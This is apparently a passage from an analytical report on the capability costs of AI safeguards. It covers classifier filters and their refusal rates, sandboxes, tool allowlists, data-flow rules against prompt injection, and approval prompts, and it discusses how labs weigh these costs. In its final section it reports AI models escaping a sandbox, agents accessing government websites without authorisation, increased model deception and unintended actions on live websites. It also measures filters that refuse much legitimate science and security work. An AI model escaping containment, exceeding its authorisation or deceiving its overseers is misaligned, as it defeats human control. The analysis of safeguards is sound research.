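The saving doesn't seem to have come from weaker protection. But the lowest vulnerability rate in the table is based on a single serious vulnerability in about 198,000 queries. At the older design's rate, testers would have found between three and four on average, with about a 12 per cent chance of finding no more than one. The final filter is probably at least as safe as the older design, but these tests can't show that it is safer.

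### Why the refusal rate fell

Cunningham and colleagues ran the final filter as a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025, and it flagged 0.05 per cent of queries. Anthropic reports this as an 87 per cent drop from the earlier 0.38 per cent. But the rebuilt older design refused only 0.073 per cent, and compared with that figure the drop is about a third. The final filter also refuses slightly more than the exchange classifier or the cascade did.

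The new architecture therefore cannot account for most of the fall from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent. Chance is unlikely to explain it, since 0.073 is well below the range of 0.23 to 0.59 that fits the 2025 sample. Different thresholds probably explain much of it. For the rebuilt design, Cunningham and colleagues chose thresholds that refused 0.1 per cent of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Sharma and colleagues had allowed refusals on the same collection to rise by up to 0.5 percentage points for multi-turn conversations, and had accepted a rate of up to 5 per cent for single questions.

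The unit of counting may also have changed. Sharma and colleagues sampled conversations, while Cunningham and colleagues define their rate as the proportion of queries refused. If a filter blocks one query in a conversation of five, the refusal rate is 100% counted by conversation but 20% counted by query. The mix of users had probably changed too. The rules, however, had expanded from chemical weapons to include biological, radiological and nuclear ones, which should have raised refusals.

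Anthropic's post describes the 0.05 per cent as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper's definition includes every flagged query. Some of the flags may have been correct, so the filter would wrongly refuse at most 0.05 per cent of traffic.

### What the average hides

As in the earlier biology example, a low average can hide a heavy burden on a small group. For any group of users,

group's block rate = overall block rate × group's share of blocks ÷ group's share of traffic

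Suppose the filter blocks 0.05 per cent of all requests, and every blocked request comes from biologists, who send 1 per cent of the total. The filter then blocks 0.05 ÷ 0.01 = 5 per cent of biologists' requests. If every blocked request instead comes from virologists, who send 0.1 per cent of the total, the filter blocks half of their requests.

A block rate as low as 5 per cent is also likely to interrupt long pieces of work. If blocks are independent, a biologist who makes 20 requests in a session has a 36 per cent chance of finishing without a block.

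Measurements of the 2025 chemical weapons filter show this kind of concentration:

| Material | Share the filter blocked |
|---|---|
| Random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% |
| Chemistry conversations from WildChat | 3.4% |
| MMLU chemistry questions (general exam level) | 1.50% |
| GPQA chemistry questions (PhD level) | 26.05% |

The first two rows exclude conversations that the model had already refused because of its own safety training, which made up another 3.6 per cent of the chemistry conversations. The filter therefore roughly doubled refusals for people asking ordinary chemistry questions. It would have blocked about a quarter of questions like those in GPQA, which are exam problems unrelated to weapons. Sharma and colleagues attribute the high rate to the classifiers' limited understanding of chemistry and expect the rate to fall as classifiers improve.

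Cunningham and colleagues don't break down the 2026 filter's 0.05 per cent by field. They do mention that the probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did when all were set to refuse the same share of WildChat. The main classifier can correct some of these errors in the final system. Still, a design can move false refusals from the general public to scientists without changing its average, and a developer who tracks only the average won't notice.

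### The filters on Claude Fable

The filters on Claude Fable 5 cover much more than weapons. When the model launched in June 2026, they diverted most requests about biology and chemistry, and many about cybersecurity, to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said the filters triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average.

That figure is a hundred times 0.05 per cent, but it is a rate per session, and a session can contain many requests. If every session had 50 requests and each request had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of triggering a filter, about 5 per cent of sessions would be affected. Comparing a rate per session with a rate per request requires knowing how many requests sessions contain and how blocks cluster within them.

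In outside tests, the filter's effect depended heavily on the subject. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model fell back to Opus on about 8 per cent of the tasks set by the testing company Artificial Analysis, mostly science questions. Vals AI, another testing company, reported refusals on nearly 100 per cent of its biology and cybersecurity questions. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures instead of letting Opus answer, Fable 5's score on a broad index fell only from 75.14 to 74.92 per cent. Its score on GPQA Diamond fell from 93.18 to 55.56 per cent, so the filter must have blocked at least 37 per cent of those questions.

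Test questions aren't a sample of what professionals ask, and the evidence from users is mostly anecdotal. *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, a French news article, reports security researchers' complaints that simple tasks such as analysing code trigger the filters. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests to different AI models, as saying that customers wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interventions.

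In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the biology filter on more detailed rules and reported that biology-related fallbacks had dropped by about 85 per cent. If the original filter diverted nearly every biology request, about 15 in 100 of those requests would still go to a weaker model. The change mainly helps people with everyday questions, such as how to read a lab result. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, which had replaced Opus 4.8 for biology. Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

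A month later, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described the same improvement more narrowly, as 85 per cent fewer triggers on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. It also promised users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, about 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Part of that reduction came from a rule change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities. But Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for the new model because the model was better at hacking, and expected to keep blocking some harmless security work.

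These changes show that a filter can refuse harmless requests either because it misclassifies them or because it correctly applies a rule that covers legitimate work. Anthropic's rules cover "dual-use" requests, which could serve either a drug developer or someone making a weapon. When the filter diverts a drug developer's request about toxicology, it is working as intended, so Anthropic doesn't count this as a false positive, even though the drug developer loses the answer. Better classifiers can reduce misclassification, but the filter will keep refusing legitimate requests that fall under the rule until the AI developer narrows it or finds a way to verify who is asking.

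Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable 5.2 also has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. The rates for earlier versions may not apply to it, because Anthropic has changed both the rules and the classifiers between releases.

### What rerouting to a weaker model costs

Sending a blocked request to a weaker model usually costs the user less than refusing it:

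loss from refusing = share blocked × stronger model's success rate

loss from rerouting = share blocked × (stronger model's success rate − weaker model's success rate)

If a filter blocks 20 per cent of a user's requests, and the stronger model would have succeeded on 80 per cent of those requests and the weaker model on 60 per cent, refusing them lowers the user's overall success rate by 16 percentage points. Rerouting them to the weaker model lowers it by 4.

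On GPQA Diamond, rerouting the blocked questions to Opus recovered more than 37 points. Fable 5 scored 93.18 per cent with rerouting, so removing the filter could have added at most 6.8 points. But GPQA Diamond is close to saturation, so a weaker model does nearly as well on it as a stronger one.

The gap is much wider on harder scientific work. Fable 5.1 scored 52.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of research tasks for agents, and Opus 5 scored 29.0. Mythos 5 is Fable 5 without some of its safeguards. In blind comparisons at its launch, Anthropic's scientists preferred its molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus models about 80 per cent of the time. Molecular biologists lose that advantage when their requests go to Opus.

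The most direct estimate of how much rerouting reduces capability comes from comparing Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are also the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 per cent and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8, with Opus 4.8 completing any task that triggered the cybersecurity filter. This comparison is close to a proper ablation, but Anthropic doesn't give a margin of error for the 5.1-point difference. If the standard error was similar to that on Terminal-Bench-Science, which was 3.5 to 4.5 points per model, chance could account for much of the difference.

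Comparing a test's diverted tasks with the rest is less reliable. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8 per cent of the tasks it completed alone and 17.6 per cent of those that the filter diverted to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks were largely scientific and may have been harder, so the difference of 5.2 points could be larger or smaller than the loss from rerouting. The reported totals are also not quite consistent. The filter reportedly affected about 35 per cent of tasks, but the combined pass rate of 22.0 per cent implies that it diverted only about 15 per cent.

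All these estimates use the unfiltered model as the baseline. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the launch, the blogger Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic would never have offered that model to everyone: "The alternative to Fable was never Mythos." On this view, customers who have 5 per cent of their requests sent to Opus should compare that with using Opus all the time. This is the right comparison for someone deciding whether to use Fable, and for most people it makes the loss from filtering look small. Biologists gain much less from Fable on this comparison, because if the filter diverts nearly everything they ask, they are already using Opus nearly all the time.

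## Sandboxes, permissions and restricted tools

Filters act on what a model reads and writes. Agents also run programs, change files and send messages, and developers limit these actions in four main ways:

| Restriction | How it works | Main losses |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated files and network | The agent can change only certain folders and reach only approved sites | Some tasks become impossible and others take more steps |
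| List of permitted tools | Software rejects calls to any other tool | The same, plus the time needed to draw up the list |
| Human approval | The agent waits until a person allows a risky action | Waiting time and human attention |
| Rules on data flow | Software tracks where information came from and blocks it from going to certain places | Legitimate tasks that combine private and outside information |

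These restrictions guard against an agent's own mistakes and against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the agent will read.

### Rules on where data may flow

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) is a design that protects agents against prompt injection. A model that sees only trusted input, such as the user's request, plans the steps in advance, so text that the agent reads later can't add new ones. CaMeL also restricts where data can go. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar et al., 2026) reports that CaMeL lowered task success by several percentage points and had a 2.8-fold token overhead. If that overhead means 2.8 times as many tokens at the same price each, it amounts to a delay of almost five months by the conversion used earlier.

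A fixed plan also rules out some kinds of work. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Sapien* that CaMeL supports only single-turn tasks. Planning in advance is difficult when a user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list, because the steps depend on the list's contents.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a data-flow rule that blocks a message to an outsider if the message contains sensitive information and untrusted text has influenced it. The paper's software, FORGE, records which documents and tool results may have influenced each action. The rule prevents an agent that has read a malicious supplier document from emailing a confidential file to the attacker. But it could also stop an agent from answering a supplier's enquiry with figures from a confidential price list, even if the user asked it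 to.

Developers lose fewer legitimate tasks when the rules are more precise. Palumbo and colleagues compared FORGE with an existing data-flow system on AgentDojo, a benchmark of short office, travel and banking tasks. The two systems stopped about the same share of attacks, but agents completed substantially more tasks with FORGE, so much of the loss under the older system was avoidable.

### Lists of permitted tools

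A fixed list of permitted tools doesn't suit a general-purpose agent, which may need to send money for one request and only read email for the next. Tiffany and colleagues tested having a model write a new list for each request. These lists are still crude, because they control which tools the agent can use but not how it uses them. In one test, a user asked an agent to complete a to-do list that had arrived by email. The model left the tool for sending email off the list of permitted tools because it seemed too risky, so the agent failed when one of the tasks required a reply.

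Tiffany and colleagues' own system, Sapien, writes more detailed rules. If a user asks the agent to refund whoever sent them money last week, the agent must first read the transactions, and can then pay only a person and an amount that appear in them. They ran four models on AgentDojo's 97 tasks and on Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks with more than 600 tools. To measure protection, they assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and checked whether the rules would still prevent the harm.

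| | No restrictions | Tool list | Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, change in tasks completed (of 97) | – | 0 to 2 fewer | 1 to 5 fewer |
| Toolathlon, successful runs (of 80) | 45 | Fewer than 43 | 43 |
| Toolathlon, average time per task (one model) | 548 s | 577 s | 679 s |
| Toolathlon, attacks prevented (same model) | 0% | 32.4% | 64.6% |

The difference between 45 and 43 successful runs could easily be due to chance. The slowdown is clearer, though it depends partly on how busy the model servers were. Toolathlon tasks took 24 per cent longer with Sapien, mainly because a model spent an average of 148 seconds writing the rules. On AgentDojo's short tasks, writing the rules took about two-thirds of the total time. Tool lists are faster but prevent only half as many attacks on Toolathlon, so the two columns show results for different levels of safety.

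When Sapien's rules blocked legitimate work, it was mostly because the model that wrote them had no access to the data. For example, one rule allowed a booking only at the "London Luxury Hotel", which the database listed as "London Luxury". Sapien gives the agent a reason for each block, and on Toolathlon the agent recovered within one retry 84 per cent of the time. Blocks were rarer on AgentDojo but more damaging, because they usually stopped the one action the task was about. Of the 20 AgentDojo runs in which Sapien blocked something, 11 failed.

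The rules sometimes helped as well. On Toolathlon tasks that the agent completed both with and without Sapien, it needed 20 per cent fewer steps with Sapien, apparently because it could read the rules and use them as a plan. A developer could give an unrestricted agent the same plan as advice, so this saving doesn't show that the restriction itself helps.

In the Toolathlon comparison, Tiffany and colleagues removed a tool for running arbitrary Python code from every version of the agent, including the nominally unrestricted one, because an agent could use it to do almost anything. The removal affected a handful of tasks, and the comparison does not measure any performance the agents lost on them.

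Smaller studies can easily miss a loss of this size. *Jev-Guard* (2026) reports that an agent completed 20 of 24 ordinary tasks both with no guard and with a set of rules, but each task accounts for more than four percentage points of the completion rate.

### An example with 100 tasks

Suppose an agent can complete all of 100 tasks in ten minutes each. The developer then withholds a tool that ten of the tasks need. For five of those ten, the agent can find a workaround that takes 30 minutes, and the other five become impossible. The agent now completes 95 tasks, a loss of five percentage points. The loss in time depends on how long it spends on the impossible ones:

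| | Tasks completed | Total time | Time per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 100 | 1,000 min | 10.0 min |
| Without it, giving up on impossible tasks at once | 95 | 1,050 min | 11.1 min |
| Without it, trying each impossible task for an hour | 95 | 1,350 min | 14.2 min |

If the agent finds only three of the five workarounds, it loses seven percentage points instead of five. A less capable agent can therefore lose more from the same restriction.

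### Restricted files, network and privileges

Davidovich and colleagues ran this comparison with 12 agents, each a model with its own software, on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, which involve programming and running computer systems. Each agent tried each task three times without restrictions and three times under a strict policy modelled on common company rules. The policy let agents connect to 205 approved internet domains, change files only in a workspace and a few other folders, and run programs only as an ordinary user. Nobody told the agents about these limits, so they discovered them through ordinary error messages.

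The researchers also checked which tasks remained possible under the policy. The benchmark's own solution still worked for 50. It failed for another 32, but they found a workaround that the policy allowed. The other seven were impossible, usually because the instructions required the agent to install something in a protected folder.

| Tasks | Success without restrictions | Success with restrictions | Cost compared with no restrictions |
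|---|---|---|---|
| Standard solution still works (50) | 73.8% | 71.8% | 1.14 times |
| Workaround needed (32) | 70.3% | 54.5% | 2.59 times |

The average loss over all 89 tasks is about 12.5 points, assuming the agents would otherwise have solved the seven impossible tasks about as often as the others. Impossible tasks account for 5.7 points, tasks that needed a workaround for another 5.7, and the remaining tasks for 1.1, which may be chance. So just over half of the loss came from tasks the agents could still have solved, and better agents might recover much of that part.

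The loss varied widely between agents. Grok 4.5's success rate fell by 7.1 points, the smallest drop among the 12 agents, but its costs rose by 167 per cent, the largest increase. Claude Sonnet 5 lost 18.3 points while its costs rose by 21 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Luna lost 18.0 points while its costs rose by 16 per cent. Small differences between agents mean little with three attempts per task, but the comparison shows that neither success nor cost alone is enough to measure the loss.

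To study one task more closely, Davidovich and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna build the program CompCert 100 times with restrictions and 100 times without. The agent succeeded about 84 per cent of the time either way, but the restrictions raised the median cost 2.9-fold, mostly because it had to assemble the missing tools itself. Success rates alone would have shown no loss on this task.

On the 82 tasks that remained possible, about 59 per cent of the additional failures were timeouts, and 37 per cent were wrong solutions. The agents almost never gave up earlier than before. This pattern resembles the last row of the example above. A developer who sets time limits by testing an unrestricted agent will therefore probably set them too low for a restricted one.

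Davidovich and colleagues also ran the agents with an open network and ordinary file access but without administrator rights. Removing those rights reduced success on the 82 possible tasks from 72.5 to 66.9 per cent, and the full policy reduced it to 65.1, so most of the loss came from removing administrator rights. But the restrictions overlap, because an ordinary user can't change most system folders anyway. The study didn't test the network or file limits separately, so it didn't measure how much either one alone reduces success.

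The estimates are probably somewhat too high for an agent whose developer had prepared it for these limits. Some of the benchmark's automatic checks looked for a program only in a folder the agent couldn't use. When the researchers corrected this, success on one task rose from 0 to 81 per cent, but the corrections reduced the average loss over all 89 tasks by only about one point.

The agents were also not used to working under such a policy. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes training an agent to use no more authority than each task needs. Under the same rules and instructions, the trained agent completed tasks without exceeding its authority 34 percentage points more often than the untrained version. Its ordinary task success also rose. This suggests that part of the loss comes from unfamiliarity, although practice on similar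 tasks might have improved the agent even without the restrictions.

Memorised answers can make the loss look smaller than it is. One of the seven impossible tasks was to count the tokens in a dataset on a blocked website. In at least one run, the agent failed to download the dataset but still submitted the exact answer, probably from memory, and passed.

Isolation takes extra computation even when it blocks nothing. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, cites an overhead of under 30 per cent on most test requests for IsolateGPT, which isolates an agent's apps from each other. DeltaBox, another system in the survey, can save an agent's state or restore an earlier one in a few milliseconds. If mistakes can be undone that quickly, a developer may need fewer restrictions on actions that affect only the sandbox.

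### Scores with and without tools

AI developers sometimes publish a model's score on a test both with and without tools such as web search or code execution. A partial restriction on the tools should lower the model's score by no more than the gap between these two scores. Suppose a model scores 60 per cent with web search and 45 per cent without it. If the developer limits searches to approved websites, the model should lose at most 15 points, because it could still score 45 without searching. If the approved sites contain most of the answers, it may lose almost nothing.

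This limit assumes that the agent uses its remaining tools sensibly. Tiffany and colleagues found that agents sometimes kept asking for a tool missing from their list until they reached a cap of 200 retries. An agent that does this can do worse with a restricted set of tools than with none, at least until its developer trains it to stop.

The limit also applies only to this test. A model that can mostly pass an exam from memory will show a small gap on it, even if the same model would be useless for doing a company's accounts without access to the company's database. And the two scores don't show where between 0 and 15 points the loss from a partial restriction lies, so the developer has to run the test a third time with that restriction in place.

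### Required formats that stop tool calls

Developers often require an agent's answers to follow a fixed format such as JSON, in which each piece of information has a labelled field, so that other programs can check and use the answers. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, found that this requirement can stop an agent from using its tools at all. They gave seven models business research tasks that needed outside information, and ran each model five times in each condition:

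| Share of runs with at least one tool call | Tools, free format | Tools, JSON required |
|---|---|---|
| Six open-weight models | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini (closed) | 100% | 100% |

The open-weight models could also produce correctly formatted answers when they had no tools. When they had to do research as well, they followed the format but skipped the research. Some left fields empty, and others made up search results.

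Li, Zhang and Lv traced the cause in SGLang, a program for running models. At each step, SGLang blocks every token that would break the required format. Qwen models begin a tool call with a tag in angle brackets, which the JSON rules never allow at that point, so the models could not call tools.

This is a fault in how the software combines two features, not evidence of a limit on what the model can do. The problem persisted when the researchers set the software to require a tool call, and when they trained a model on up to 6,000 further examples, because neither change removes the block.

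The paper is inconsistent about the cause. One passage attributes the problem mainly to the models because it also occurred in vLLM, another program for running them. But vLLM can also enforce formats by blocking tokens, so that result isn't evidence against the software explanation. Li, Zhang and Lv traced the fault only in SGLang and only for Qwen's way of calling tools. The cause is probably the same in the other open-weight models, but the paper doesn't confirm this.

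Running the model in two passes avoided the problem. The model first used its tools with no required format, then wrote the final answer in JSON with the tools switched off. Every trial then used tools and produced a valid answer, but required one more round of model computation and repeated some text. The capability cost of requiring the format is therefore at most that extra computation, although a simple test with and without the format would have shown a complete loss of the ability to use tools. Software that allowed either a tool call or a formatted answer at each step might avoid even the extra round.

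### Approval prompts and sandboxes in Claude Code

Human approval takes people's time and attention, which benchmarks don't measure. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally let the model read files freely but asked the user before the model changed a file, ran most commands or used the network. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) says constant approvals slow development and lead to "approval fatigue", in which users stop looking closely at what they approve.

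Anthropic then added a sandbox that lets Claude change files in its workspace and run commands there without asking, but blocks network access by default. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84 per cent. Before the change, users had been approving about 93 per cent of permission prompts.

A sandbox can therefore increase the work that an agent gets done, if the alternative is to approve each step. Suppose an agent needs 20 minutes of working time for a task and asks for approval 50 times, and the user takes a minute on average to notice and answer. Reducing the prompts by 84 per cent leaves eight:

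| | Agent working | Waiting for approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 20 min | 0 min | 20 min |
| Approval prompts | 20 min | 50 min | 70 min |
| Sandbox | 20 min | 8 min | 28 min |

The task takes eight minutes longer in the sandbox than without restrictions, but 42 minutes less than with approval prompts. Even if the sandbox doubled the agent's working time, the task would take only 48 minutes.

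The capability cost, as defined earlier, is the eight minutes, because the baseline is an unconstrained agent. A company that would never run an unrestricted agent should compare the sandbox with approval prompts instead, much as Mowshowitz argued about Fable's filters. But many people run Claude Code with neither a sandbox nor approval prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25 per cent of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off. For those users, a sandbox can only add delays and blocked actions.

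A sandbox also takes work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as "safe but high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. Full isolation can also make an agent less reliable and harder for companies to monitor. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, at first ran entirely inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer), and the product was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Companies' security software also couldn't see inside the virtual machine.

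Auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a classifier that checks the agent's actions. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, it wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent. If such errors are independent, a session with 200 tool calls has a 55 per cent chance of at least one. Each error usually leads to only one retry, because the agent receives the reason for the block and tries another approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent stops and asks the user. The classifier also uses a few extra tokens per action. Anthropic no longer charges Claude Code users for these on most of its subscription plans.

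Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its business plans ship about 25 per cent more pull requests (proposed changes to a program), but it doesn't say whether it assigned users to the mode at random. People who adopt the mode early may be more productive anyway, or may give the agent more work, and the number of changes is a poor measure of their value. The published figures on the sandbox count prompts rather than minutes, so they don't measure the time saved. A randomised test that recorded waiting time, completed work and later corrections would give a much better estimate.

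Saving the user's attention is a gain only if the agent remains as safe. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to use Claude Code on a practice project and replaced one of the approval prompts with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6 per cent of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent. The testers might have been more careful with their own work, but their refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. On this evidence, the typical user gives up little protection by no longer approving every action. Careful reviewers may give up more, since auto mode missed 17 per cent of a small set of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

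Letting users write their own rules in advance also reduces interruptions, but it can weaken protection. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people oversaw an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. In an analysis of 94 participants, user-written rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than human approval and 19 points less than automatic review. The agent still completed most of the necessary actions, so measuring only completed work would not have revealed the weaker protection.

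## How reported costs affect what laboratories adopt

Leike wanted low alignment taxes because high ones discourage companies from adopting safer methods. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* argues that companies in a highly competitive market can't accept significant taxes unless someone enforces the same standards on all of them. Events since then partly support this. Leading laboratories have asked for rules that bind their rivals and have weakened their own unilateral promises. But they have also accepted some large costs alone, often without publishing an estimate.

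### Leike's competition argument

Suppose several companies sell language models that are about equally capable, and one of them adds a constraint that makes its model worse at some task. The company loses customers if three premises hold: customers notice the loss, rivals don't pay the same cost, and customers can switch. Roughly,

revenue lost = share from customers who notice × share of those with an unconstrained alternative × share of those who switch

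If customers who bring in 20 per cent of a company's revenue notice the loss of capability, and half of them have a good alternative, and half of those leave, the company loses 5 per cent of its revenue. If any of these three shares is zero, it loses no revenue to competitors.

Leike thought that even a 10 per cent performance tax might be prohibitive, because a company that is 10 per cent more expensive than its competitors could lose many customers in the long run. Switching is especially easy for customers whose own software sends requests to a model through an API.

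With costs falling 13-fold a year, a 10 per cent overhead puts a company about two weeks behind, by the earlier conversion. Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 two to three months apart, so its customers waited longer than that for improvements. A permanent disadvantage is still worse than a wait between releases, because customers have time to act on it.

Even a company with no competitors would have reasons to avoid constraints that weaken its models, raise development costs or delay releases. Customers value a weaker model less, and each day of delay loses sales. A laboratory's rejection of such a constraint therefore doesn't by itself confirm that competition was the reason.

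### Whether customers notice

DeepSeek kept its language consistency reward despite a slight measured loss in accuracy, saying that people prefer readable reasoning. If they do, the reward may have attracted more customers than the loss drove away. Few customers could have noticed such a small loss anyway, so the decision is a weak test of Leike's argument.

Fable's filters are a better test, because biologists and security researchers noticed them immediately. Some customers reportedly wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions, which is what Leike would predict. But three months after Fable 5's launch, Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race and had been profitable for two quarters in a row.

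Anthropic might have sold even more without the filters. Leike's argument also depends on the competing models being about equally capable, and a company with a better model can bear a larger tax. Anthropic's success therefore shows only that a company can impose noticeable filters and still prosper.

Constraints can also attract job candidates. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks new recruits who came because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then nearly always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this effect but notes that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices. Rivals may therefore overestimate how much a practice matters to recruits.

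In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls the aim a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety. A constraint that helps a company hire good researchers may be worth adopting even if the company loses some sales.

### Rivals that do not pay

Leike gives the example of DALL·E 2, whose competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer safety measures and became more widely used. He points out that this is only a correlation, since the products differed in other ways.

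The laboratories' policies give more direct evidence that they watch their rivals. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would publicly acknowledge any adjustment. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this provision.

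In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections. This argument applies Leike's second premise to safety instead of sales. Dropping the commitments also spared Anthropic a possible commercial loss, and outsiders can't tell how much that influenced the decision.

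Critics did not accept the company's reasoning. In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. The organisers also cited the dropped commitments. By their count, the statement gathered more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Amodei maintains that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replies that the company sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice.

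In a newer promise, Anthropic says that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on improving future ones. *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) quotes Amodei acknowledging that this is "much shorter" than the 60 or more days Anthropic proposes for all developers. The two periods allow a rough comparison between what a company will do alone and what it wants everyone to do.

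If a company trains a new leading model every two to three months, a 60-day wait would leave it only a few weeks to use each model in developing the next, while a 14-day wait would leave it most of that time. Competition probably explains much of the difference between the two waits, though Amodei also argues that a short delay is enough to prevent the fastest feedback loop, in which each new model immediately starts improving its successor.

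AI companies sometimes match a rival's public commitment. After Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 to do the same. Two months later, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but says they fall short of the access Altman promised.

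### Switching, and work that has no customers

A company can lose fewer customers over a constraint if it exempts those most affected. Anthropic, for example, sells one model in two forms. Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, is available to everyone, while approved organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can use Mythos. Anthropic says the safeguards are meant to prevent misuse, but the arrangement also keeps some customers who would otherwise have the strongest reason to leave. It helps independent researchers less, because they may find it harder to get approval.

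Constraints on work inside a laboratory don't directly drive customers away. Leike gives the example of a company that uses AI systems to do alignment research. If that research would normally use computation equal to 1 per cent of a new model's development cost, a 1,000 per cent tax raises the figure to 11 per cent. Leike therefore thought that even a 10-fold or 100-fold tax might be acceptable for such work. This reasoning holds only if the tax doesn't grow from one generation of models to the next.

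Delay is harder to accept, even inside a laboratory. Leike warned that developers would have to slow down or pause if alignment research couldn't keep up with capabilities, and that this would be very difficult to coordinate. Laboratories nevertheless began to pause in 2026.

### Costs accepted without a published estimate

In August 2026, OpenAI paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives a second reason: early evidence that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* notes that OpenAI had not said when its largest reinforcement learning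 run would resume.

OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in September too, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. A week later, it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. The Wall Street Journal also reported more deception by the model.

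A benchmark that counts finished tasks would probably reward such persistence. By that measure, holding the model back meant losing capability, even though the same persistence may have been part of the safety problem.

OpenAI later said that the September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026), a Chinese news report. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, OpenAI says that its stricter requirements are slowing releases. These requirements include training models without an internet connection, automatically stopping the work if a model gets online, and being able to halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

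Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of a new model by six weeks, and said that no safety incident had caused the delay. By the same conversion, a six-week delay is equivalent to an overhead of about 34 per cent, over three times the tax that Leike thought might be prohibitive. This probably overstates the loss, because the delay may not have postponed the release by a full six weeks, and the company could use its chips and researchers for other work in the meantime.

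In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. It called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The company didn't estimate the cost of the suspension. Part of that cost may be less realistic safety testing, because an agent without internet access behaves less like the one customers will use.

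Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, from September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so it shows only what loss of capability the company intends to accept. The company planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. How much capability the models lose will depend on whether they can distinguish a forbidden workaround from a permitted one.

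These companies may also have expected to benefit from caution. OpenAI announced the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, as pressure on the industry grew. Altman says in Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) that the greater focus on safety will have a cost but will be worth it to maintain confidence that American companies are developing AI responsibly. A company that fears losing public trust, or expects stricter laws, may decide that a pause would harm it less than another incident.

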